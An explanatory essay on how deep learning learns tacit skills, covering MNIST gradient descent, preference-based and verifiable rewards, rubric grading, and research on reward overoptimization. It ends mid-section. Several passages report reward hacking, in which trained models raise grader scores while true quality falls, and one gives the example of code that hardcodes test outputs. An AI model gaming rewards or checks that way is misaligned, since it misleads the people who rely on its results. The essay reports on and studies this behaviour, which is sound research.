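# How deep learning acquires skills nobody can state as rules, and why it needs good priors

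## Tasks whose rules nobody can write down

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the steps of the task. Engineers supply examples of the task, or a way of scoring attempts at it, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until its outputs score well. Programs made this way recognise faces, transcribe speech, write prose and drive cars. People find most of these tasks easy to do but hard to explain. This is a problem for ordinary programming, because it requires a person to write a rule, an explicit procedure that fixes the output for every input, and nobody can write one for these tasks.

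### Telling a 4 from a 9

Reading handwritten digits is a task of this kind that is small enough to follow all the way through. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used as a standard exercise since the 1990s, each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The program receives 784 numbers, each giving the darkness of one pixel, and must identify the digit from them.

It is hard to write rules that tell a handwritten 4 from a 9. One rule is that a 9 has a closed loop at the top and a 4 is open there, but some people write a 4 as printers do, with the diagonal joined to the stem, and the loop of a hurried 9 may not close. Another is that a 4 has straight strokes and corners while a 9 is round, but some people give their 9 a nearly triangular head, and a quick 4 can have a left side as curved as a "u". A third is that the crossbar of a 4 sticks out to the right of the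 stem. It often does, but in many 4s it stops at the stem, and in some 9s the end of the loop extends past the stem. A programmer could combine the three rules by majority vote and add exceptions wherever the vote is wrong, but the list of exceptions would grow with every new batch of handwriting.

A worse difficulty is that "loop", "stem" and "corner" name things a person already sees, while the computer has only darkness values. Each word therefore needs further rules for how dark a pixel must be to count as ink, how wide a gap must be before a loop counts as open, or how far a stem may lean. A one-pixel gap may be a slip of the pen in one person's writing but distinguish the two digits in another's. A ten-year-old reads nearly all the digits correctly, and would probably explain how with the same three faulty rules.

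### Polanyi's paradox

The best-known description of this situation comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot put fully into words. Faces are a standard example, since most people can pick an acquaintance out of a crowd, but hardly anyone can describe the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth that they go by. Some definite process still takes place in the brain of a person who reads a 9, but the person has no access to it and so cannot dictate it to a programmer.

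Engineers met this obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs made of if-then rules obtained by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, had several hundred rules. One was roughly "if the organism is gram-positive, is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence that it is a streptococcus." This approach worked tolerably well where specialists already reasoned in such terms. Elsewhere, specialists gave textbook rules but departed from them on real cases without being able to say why, and the engineers patched the program by hand. By 1977, Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, was describing the acquisition of knowledge from experts as the field's bottleneck. MYCIN also left the tacit part of the job to a person, who had to look through the microscope and judge that the organisms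 were round and in chains.

The economist David Autor coined the name "Polanyi's paradox" in his 2014 paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, which tried to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Computers had replaced people in routine tasks that could be written down as instructions, many of them in middle-income office and production jobs. Abstract work that calls for problem-solving, intuition or persuasion had proved hard to automate, as had manual work that calls for recognising objects, adapting to a changing scene and dealing with people. Autor expected much of this work to remain hard to automate, and thought that journalists and expert commentators overestimated how far machines would replace human labour. He saw two ways round the paradox. Engineers could simplify the surroundings until a rigid program could cope, or they could have machines infer the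 tacit rules from data, though he was unsure how much the second approach could achieve. He thought Google's experimental car was an example of the first, because it depended on painstakingly prepared maps and a human had to take over when the road differed from the map, for instance at an unexpected detour.

In 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, sells rides in driverless cars in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Hubbard (2026) calculated from regulators' data that it completed about 1.5 million of these rides in California in September (*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance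 in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of about 58.

Waymo made this comparison itself and concedes that no perfectly comparable data exist. The human benchmark leaves out freeways. The analysts cited in Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, so part of Autor's objection still holds. Remote staff still help the cars, at about four stops per hundred rides by Hubbard's count, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months this summer. Still, a task that economists used as an example of what machines could not do is now a commercial service, though with restrictions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) discusses how the system handles sudden detours and police officers who direct traffic by hand, but it gives no success rates for either.

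Nobody at Waymo wrote a complete rule for merging into traffic. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company relied for years on recordings of people driving. It now draws more on its cars' driverless miles, along with simulated traffic in which the driving model receives rewards and penalties for its actions. The digits example shows more clearly what "learning" means in such a system.

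### How a network learns the digits

Suppose that people have gone through several thousand images and labelled each one as a 4 or a 9. The simplest network for the job multiplies each pixel value *x*ᵢ by an adjustable number of its own, a weight *w*ᵢ, and adds up the products to get a score:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₈₄*x*₇₈₄

Another formula, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the image shows a 9. At the start, the weights are small random numbers, so the answers are useless.

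Training needs a measure of how bad the answers are, called the loss. The usual choice is −ln *p* if the image shows a 9 and −ln(1 − *p*) if it shows a 4. This loss is almost zero for a correct answer given a probability near 1, and very large for a wrong answer given the same probability.

Gradient descent then uses calculus to find, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Together, these rates form the gradient. The procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For this network, the rate for weight *w*ᵢ is (*p* − *y*)*x*ᵢ, where *y* is 1 for a 9 and 0 for a 4.

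Suppose an image of a 9 has 100 fully inked pixels, each of value 1, with blank paper elsewhere, and the network currently gives it a probability of 0.20 of being a 9. The loss is 1.61 and *p* − *y* is −0.8. With a step size of 0.01, the weight for each inked pixel rises by 0.008 and the others don't change. Together, these 100 small changes add 0.8 to the score, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.36 and cuts the loss to 1.03. The procedure repeats this step over thousands of images, usually averaging over a small batch at a time, and the weights settle at values that work for both the 4s and the 9s.

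A network this simple cannot detect a gap between two strokes, because each pixel counts for or against a 9 in the same way whatever the other pixels hold. Deep networks solve this by adding layers between the pixels and the answer. Each unit in a layer takes its own weighted sum of the values from the layer below, replaces a negative sum with zero, and passes the result to the layer above. One intermediate layer of 100 units raises the number of adjustable values from 784 to 78,601, if each unit also adds its own constant. The training procedure stays the same, except that an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, starting from the output. Training sets the intermediate units' weights and so determines what they respond to, without an engineer assigning any of them to loops or stems.

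A program that stored every training image with its label would make no errors on those images but could not label a new one, so a low loss on the training images is not enough to show that it has learned the task. Engineers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and use them only for testing. MNIST reserves 10,000 of its 70,000 images for this. Doing well on inputs that were not in the training data is called generalization, and it is what people mean when they say a network has a skill.

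The mathematical study of learning as something distinct from programming owes much to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. His paper *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) starts from the observation that humans seem to pick up new concepts without being explicitly programmed, and defines learning as the acquisition of knowledge "in the absence of explicit programming". Valiant specified how a learner gathers information, then worked out which classes of concepts it could learn in a polynomial number of steps, meaning that the number may grow as a fixed power of the problem's size but not exponentially. Some useful classes met this standard, including certain concepts built from yes-or-no features, but computational complexity seemed to seriously limit what else could be learned. Even in this early theory, then, learnability depended on the class of concepts.

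### Rule, target and prior

People wrote the rules for computing the digit network's score and loss and for changing its weights, but they did not write the procedure for turning pixels into digits. Instead they supplied a target, which is what engineers train a system to achieve when it is defined by examples, comparisons or scores rather than by a rule. Here the labels define the target. To label an image, a person only has to recognise a 9, which people can do without being able to explain how. Their tacit knowledge thus gets into the network without being put into words. During training, the weights receive only the training signal, which is narrower than the target. It consists of the numbers that measure how close the network came, in this case the difference *p* − *y* for each image. Such numbers can also come from the preferences of human judges or the outcomes of actions.

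Many different functions can meet the same target. The program that stores images and the network that generalizes can both be perfect on the training data, and so can any number of other functions that disagree about the next digit. Each candidate function from inputs to outputs is called a hypothesis. A learner's inductive bias is everything, apart from the task's data, that makes it favour one hypothesis that fits the data over another. The program that stores images also has an inductive bias, but it is useless for recognizing new digits.

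"Prior" is the older, statistical word for much the same thing, and it has a strict sense and a loose one. Strictly, a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before the learner has seen the data. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after data *D*:

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*D*)

Suppose hypothesis A classifies digits by their shape, and hypothesis B does the same except that it gives a different answer whenever the bottom-left pixel is dark. If that pixel is blank in every training image, P(*D* | *h*) is the same for both, so training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. A learner that starts by giving A a probability of 1 in 100 and B a probability of 1 in 10,000 will still consider A a hundred times more probable than B after a million such images.

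Deep learning engineers seldom write down such a distribution, and gradient descent produces a single set of weights rather than probabilities for rival hypotheses. Engineers use "prior" loosely to mean the inductive bias a learner brings to a task, including whatever it learned earlier. Waymo uses the word even more loosely in one post, calling its detailed street maps a "prior" because the car has them before its sensors report anything, although the company describes the map as one more input. In the same post, Waymo credits large networks with learning from data what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors", meaning the engineers' own guesses.

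### When people do know the rule

People can write down the rules for some tasks, and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks his field has forgotten this. In a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, he grants that explicit rules failed at face recognition, but he complains that researchers now insist on learning from data even where people have explicit knowledge and would willingly share it. He calls this "Polanyi's revenge". He has heard of companies that turn their written operating procedures into training data so that a system can learn the procedures from the data. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the manual and tries to infer it from watching colleagues, which would be extremely inefficient even if it occasionally turned up something the manual had missed. A system that cannot take explicit advice is also hard to question when its decision affects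 someone.

He mocks a paper on solving Rubik's Cube from billions of examples when the rules of the puzzle are simple. That objection applies only to relearning the rules of a game, which are different from a rule for playing it well. The program he seems to have in mind, DeepCubeA, used the rules to make its practice positions, by applying legal moves to a solved cube. It learned to estimate how many moves separate a scrambled cube from a solved one, and there is no short formula for that in the rules.

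Kambhampati also considers the reply that human brains are neural networks and eventually arrived at explicit knowledge, so pure learning may get there too. He answers that it may, but people are deploying systems now. Waymo's engineers have come to a similar view about cars. In their design, a learned model proposes a path, and a separate layer checks it against physical limits and traffic law and can block it, though Waymo notes that this layer also uses learned components. Competitors increasingly rely on a single network that runs from sensors to steering. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo's head of onboard software on the risks of that approach, though he is defending his own product.

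Yet the same company has been discarding other hand-made structure. The industry used to build separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and handling traffic lights, and Waymo has folded such modules into a few large networks. These choices are consistent. People set the speed limit, so its written form is the correct one, and a network that estimates it from traffic can only do worse. A programmer's list of the cues that mark a pedestrian is a guess about a tacit skill, no more reliable than the closed loop that was supposed to mark a 9. Kambhampati's objection is therefore sound for rules that people made, but has little force against discarding guesses about tacit skills. Much knowledge falls between these two kinds, true but incomplete, and he admits that nobody has a fully principled way to combine it with learning. He suggests that it can often provide only "an initial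 bias that gets refined through learning", which is a prior in the loose sense.

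## How a target is set without stating a rule

Labelled digits define a target by giving the right answer for every image. For many tasks, nobody can give the right answer, or paying people to give it is too expensive. Engineers then take answers from existing text, ask people to choose between two outputs, write a program that checks results, or have a model grade outputs against written criteria. Each method turns something people can do into numbers that training can use, but misses part of what people want.

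### Labelled examples

The network described earlier chose between a 4 and a 9. A network that reads all ten digits computes ten scores, *z*₀ to *z*₉, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*p*ₖ = *e*^(*z*ₖ) / (*e*^(*z*₀) + *e*^(*z*₁) + … + *e*^(*z*₉))

The loss, generally called cross-entropy, is again −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the digit on the label. For example, if an image is labelled 9, the network might score it 2 for "9", 1 for "4", 0 for "7" and −2 for each of the other seven digits. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and seven times 0.135, which add up to 12.05. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.61 for a 9, 0.23 for a 4 and 0.08 for a 7, so the loss is −ln 0.61, or 0.49.

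As before, the rate at which the loss changes with each score is the network's probability minus the target probability, which is 1 for the labelled digit and 0 for the rest. This gives −0.39 for the 9, +0.23 for the 4 and +0.08 for the 7. The single label is therefore enough for gradient descent to adjust all ten scores, raising the score for 9 and lowering the others. It lowers the score for 4 the most because the network gave 4 the highest probability of any wrong digit.

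A network can use this signal to learn any judgement that people make reliably about an input, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or which words a recording contains. It can also learn actions. In a recording of a person driving, the camera images are the input and the driver's steering is the label.

With this method, the labellers' mistakes become part of the target. If 70 people out of 100 read a scrawl as a 9 and 30 read it as a 4, the average loss is lowest when the network gives the 9 a probability of 0.70, even if the writer meant a 4. Random mistakes average out over many labels, but a mistake that most labellers share stays in the target. The method also works only if somebody can produce the right answer. An essay question has no single correct essay to use as a label, and few people could demonstrate how to move a robot whose body is nothing like their own.

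### Predicting the next token

Language models get most of their training from text that people wrote for other reasons. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the token that actually came next serves as the label. For a passage of *T* tokens, the loss is the average cross-entropy:

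*L* = −(1/*T*) × the sum over *t* of ln P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

A token to which the network assigned probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. A thousand-word page yields more than a thousand labelled examples without anyone labelling them by hand.

The single task of predicting what comes next in a text can teach a network many things, because different passages require different knowledge. To reliably predict what follows "17 × 6 =", the network must either have stored the product or be able to multiply. Predicting the second half of a bilingual document well requires translation, and predicting the last line of a proof well requires some understanding of the proof.

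The network learns to predict what people wrote, which is often neither true nor helpful. If most writers repeat a misconception, a network that repeats it gets a lower loss than one that corrects it. A question in a phrasebook usually comes before another question, so a good predictor may respond to "Where is the nearest pharmacy?" with "How much does this cost?" The loss also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. Writing "large" where the author wrote "big" counts as an error, and so does a wrong digit in a drug dose.

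OpenAI reported in 2022 that human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, which it had also trained on human feedback, to those of a model with 175 billion weights without comparable training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites this result as a reason to add training on human feedback. Learning to predict text had not taught the larger model to do what the raters asked, even with over a hundred times as many weights.

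### Comparing two outputs

People who could not write a good summary, or give one a consistent mark out of ten, can often still say which of two summaries they prefer. To use these choices, engineers train a reward model, a network that takes an output and returns a single number *r*. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

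P(A beats B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

σ is the formula that converted the two-digit network's score into a probability. Equal scores give 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952, and Elo chess ratings use the same idea. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The loss is −ln of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. If the reward model scored A one point above B and the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent raises B's score and lowers A's. Once the reward model fits the choices well enough, it can score any number of outputs that nobody has looked at. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then adjusts the main network to produce higher-scoring outputs.

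It isn't clear how anyone would write a formula that scores a backflip, but a person can see which of two attempts looks more like one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) showed that such comparisons can train a skill with surprisingly little human effort. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used them to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips and land upright each time.

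Three processes ran at the same time. The robot's control network practised in simulation and adjusted its weights to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicted. The system picked pairs of one- or two-second clips from this practice and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called them equally good or declined to compare them. The system also kept refitting the reward model to all the choices made so far. A clip's score was the sum of the scores of its separate moments, so the reward model could learn which moments were good from choices between whole clips. The researchers trained several copies of the reward model on different samples of the choices and asked people about the pairs for which the copies' predictions differed most, although this selection method made results worse on some tasks.

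They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability for a gap of 1 from 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps it from exceeding 0.95, however large the gap. Without this assumption, one careless click on an obvious pair would produce a very large loss and distort the scores.

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. That is under four seconds per comparison, which fits the three to five seconds that paid contractors needed in the same paper's other experiments. But the researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, so this result is not evidence about untrained raters. They could only show videos of the backflip because no true score for one exists.

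Their measurements come from tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary training on the true reward, though they ran each task only once. Seven Atari games gave mixed results with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro it did better than the same kind of training on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, while the game gives points only for cars passed.

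The method failed when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The comparisons covered only early, clumsy play, so the reward model had little basis for scoring better play. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

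Language models now learn from comparisons in much the same way, except that raters compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It can teach tone, tact and usefulness, which nobody has managed to define, but it also teaches the raters' weaknesses. People tend to prefer long answers, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that reward models can pick up this preference. A comparison also can't teach anything the rater fails to notice, such as an error in a field the rater doesn't know.

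### Checking the outcome

For some tasks, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The rules of chess determine who won, a compiler and a set of tests can show whether code works, and a sum has a known answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert describes how engineers use such checks to train language models. They ask a model for the sum of all primes below 20, use a short program to extract the final answer, and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, they run the model's code and check that it gives 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term "verifiable rewards" for such scores.

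A single 1 or 0 says nothing about which step was good, so training has to find that out by comparing attempts. One widely used method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, set it out, the method takes each answer's reward *R*ᵢ, subtracts the group's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation *s*:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / *s*

Training then makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so the method needs a starting model that succeeds at least sometimes. Lambert notes that engineers may train a model on the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, and that the improvement carries over to new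 questions and to some subjects outside the training set.

People supply only the problems and a way to check the answers, so the network can find methods that nobody has demonstrated. A winning move in a game counts as winning even if no expert would have played it, whereas a rater's comparison of two proofs depends on what the rater can follow.

A check covers only what its author thought to test. A program that stores the numbers 0, 1 and 55 and returns nonsense for every other input would also pass the three Fibonacci tests. A reward based only on the final answer gives full credit to a wrong argument that happens to end in 77. Lambert writes that most engineers train on mathematics and code without a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in those domains, but that robustness can extend only as far as the checks are thorough. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation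 to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes researchers who added written criteria to mathematics training to penalise spurious steps that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

### Grading against a rubric

No program can check whether medical advice is sound or an explanation is clear. For such work, engineers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each of them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as a weighted share:

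*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. In one example, a patient with severely acidic blood needs sodium bicarbonate, and the question is how much to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends a cautious first dose of about 150. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are applying the formula and recommending the safe dose. Three others are important, one is optional, and one covers the pitfall of leaving out the danger of overcorrection.

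In training, the researchers weighted these four grades at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so this answer can earn at most 5.3 points. Partial credit helps a weak model improve step by step, but it can also reward an answer with a serious error. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data and interprets them correctly, but recommends all 780 units at once, five times the right dose, would still earn 2.0 points, for a reward of 0.38.

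Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on rubrics that other language models had written with the help of reference answers. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the same model trained on plain marks out of ten. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent, because the model that graded HealthBench had also given the rewards in training.

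A smaller experiment tested where the gain came from. Training on plain marks gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%, and letting the grader see a reference answer raised that to 31.7%. Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, and rubrics based on reference answers gave 35.9%, about as good as rubrics written by people (34.8%). Much of the gain therefore came from telling the grader what a good answer contains, whether through a reference answer or a rubric. The best results came from showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark, because the formula's fixed weights proved brittle.

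Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined where such training goes wrong. They trained the same model with a weaker grader and with a stronger one, then had three leading models from different companies regrade the answers. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected. With the weaker grader on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one.

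Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. A rubric is a partial rule and still has Polanyi's problem, because its writers can list only the qualities they can name. Many of the criteria they name are met by including something, which is easier to do in a longer answer.

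### What can be specified and what can be verified

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, described neural networks as a new kind of software, in which people specify an objective and gradient descent searches for a program that meets it. He returned to the idea in November 2025, arguing that while ordinary software easily automates tasks people can specify, neural networks do the same for tasks they can verify (quoted in Willison 2025).

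Training depends on how far a system can practise, and Karpathy names three conditions for that. The environment must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. Programming meets all three. In another post, Willison quotes Karpathy giving programming's explicit, verifiable rewards as one reason why a company's AI models can now restructure a whole code base while its chatbot's voice mode still fumbles simple questions.

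An article published by O'Reilly describes a task that fails one of the conditions. The software developer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself and found some big errors, along with many subtle ones that nobody else would have detected. Writing a biography is resettable, since the system can start another draft, and efficient, since each draft takes little effort to produce. It is not rewardable, because scoring a draft properly would require Bray to read it. A model that compared each claim with its cited source might have caught the places where the source did not support the text at all. But a plausible, wrong account of why he left a job would still score full marks if no source contradicted it.

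Other tasks are hard to learn by trial and error because some mistakes cannot be undone. Collisions on public roads are an example, and they are one reason for training driving models in simulated traffic.

More tasks can meet Karpathy's third condition than it seems, because people can build an automated score where none exists. A backflip had no such score until Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to people's choices, and medical advice had none until somebody wrote rubrics and had a model apply them. Both tasks then met all three conditions. However, a reward model's score is an estimate of what people would say, while the score for a game of chess is the outcome itself. The two kinds of score behave very differently when a system practises against them for a long time.

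Karpathy's conditions also apply only to learning by practice. Text prediction meets none of them in any interesting sense, yet language models gained much of their knowledge from it. Karpathy has since added that capability also depends on what the laboratories choose to train on. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports Karpathy's example, the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chess was equally verifiable for both models, so verifiability alone can't explain the improvement.

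### When the score rises and quality falls

Every training signal is a proxy for what people want. Economists and engineers often cite Goodhart's law here, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The adage does not explain why optimizing a proxy would make quality fall rather than just stop improving.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain a fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances:

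expected gain in quality = gain in proxy × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent gain is real, but quality still goes up whenever the proxy does. Quality can fall only if the proxy's largest errors are on the outputs that optimisation favours.

An example with starting numbers from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens. A model answers a question with a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, perhaps a confident tone. If only the bad answer has this feature, the rewards for the good, mediocre and bad answers are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/λ), where *r* is its reward and a smaller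 λ means harder optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities.

| Optimisation | Chance of the bad answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Mild (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Hard (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mainly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, which improves quality. The reward model looks sound because it ranks these two common answers correctly and the third hardly ever appears. Harder optimisation then shifts probability to that rare third answer, which the reward model overrates.

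Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" score. They used it to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to reproduce those labels. When they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising.

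They tracked the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the outputs of the optimised model. Writing *d* for its square root, they found two curves for the gold score:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) when they picked the best of *n* sampled outputs

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) when they used reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers settled on it after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

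"True quality" in this experiment means agreement with one particular model, which is a limitation. But the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, so careless labelling cannot explain the decline, and an imperfect copy of that model was enough to cause it.

Not every imperfect proxy produces a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the accuracy that matters is accuracy among the best outputs, because optimisation leads to those. A reward model's average accuracy on ordinary outputs can therefore be a poor guide to how much optimisation it can withstand before results get worse.

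Newer training methods show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, two graders scored its answers to unfamiliar questions. One was the grader used in training, and the other was a stronger model from a different company. The stronger grader's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and were lower by step 600, while the training grader's scores kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's scores fell by 21.5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in a grader could not make the scores diverge like this, but they cannot rule out that the stronger grader's errors changed as the answers did.

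Methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve above fits them too. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose correct answers fell from 42 out of 84 to 28 between training steps 15 and 45, while its reward rose. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal phrasing.

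More human feedback improves true quality, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion weights and varied the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of ln *M* or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Over the range they tested, √(ln *M*) rises by only 40%. Optimising further than the comparisons can support brings no benefit and may reduce quality. Their measurements fit the square-root curve very well, but fit plain ln *M* almost equally well in several tests, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

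The available remedies delay or reduce the decline. Yang and colleagues hid a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step so that the model could not rely on any one of them. This cut the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows the decline, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), though each round helps less than the last. A stronger grader helped more in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. With the weaker one, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the stronger one it was still rising when training ended.

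All these experiments used small models by the standards of 2026, so they don't show how large the effect is in the leading commercial systems. In all of them, the training score kept rising after quality had peaked, so the researchers could not use it to decide when to stop. Most relied instead on a judge that was not used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They took answers the model gave when shown the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. In every run, the two probabilities were closest within 100 training steps of the point where the outside judges' marks peaked.

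## Why training data alone cannot determine the skill

Even a training signal that measures exactly what people want covers only the inputs that occur in training. As the digits example showed, functions that give the same outputs on all of those inputs can give different outputs on the next one, and the training data cannot determine which is right. The proof works by counting functions, and it applies to any learner, not just neural networks.

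### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. A learner has to find a function whose inputs and outputs are both whole numbers from 0 to 18. It is given that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and it must predict the output for 0.

Most people would answer 0, because the function that returns its input fits all three examples. But a function of this kind can be any table of 19 entries, each holding one of 19 values. The examples fix three entries and leave 16 free, so 19^16 functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. Fixing the entry for 0 as well leaves 15 free. So 19^15 of the fitting functions, about 15 quintillion, send 0 to 0, and the same number send it to each of the other 18 values.

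If there are *n* inputs and *k* possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs for *m* of the inputs, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data. At any unseen input, *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these functions give each possible output. More examples reduce the number of functions that fit, but each output at an unseen input still comes from an equal number of them. For example, with 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs, a learner that has seen 18 inputs is left with 19 functions, one for each possible output at the last input.

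Most of these functions are arbitrary tables that nobody would take seriously, but some have short formulas. Suppose arithmetic wraps round after 18, as hours do on a clock, and consider this function:

*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

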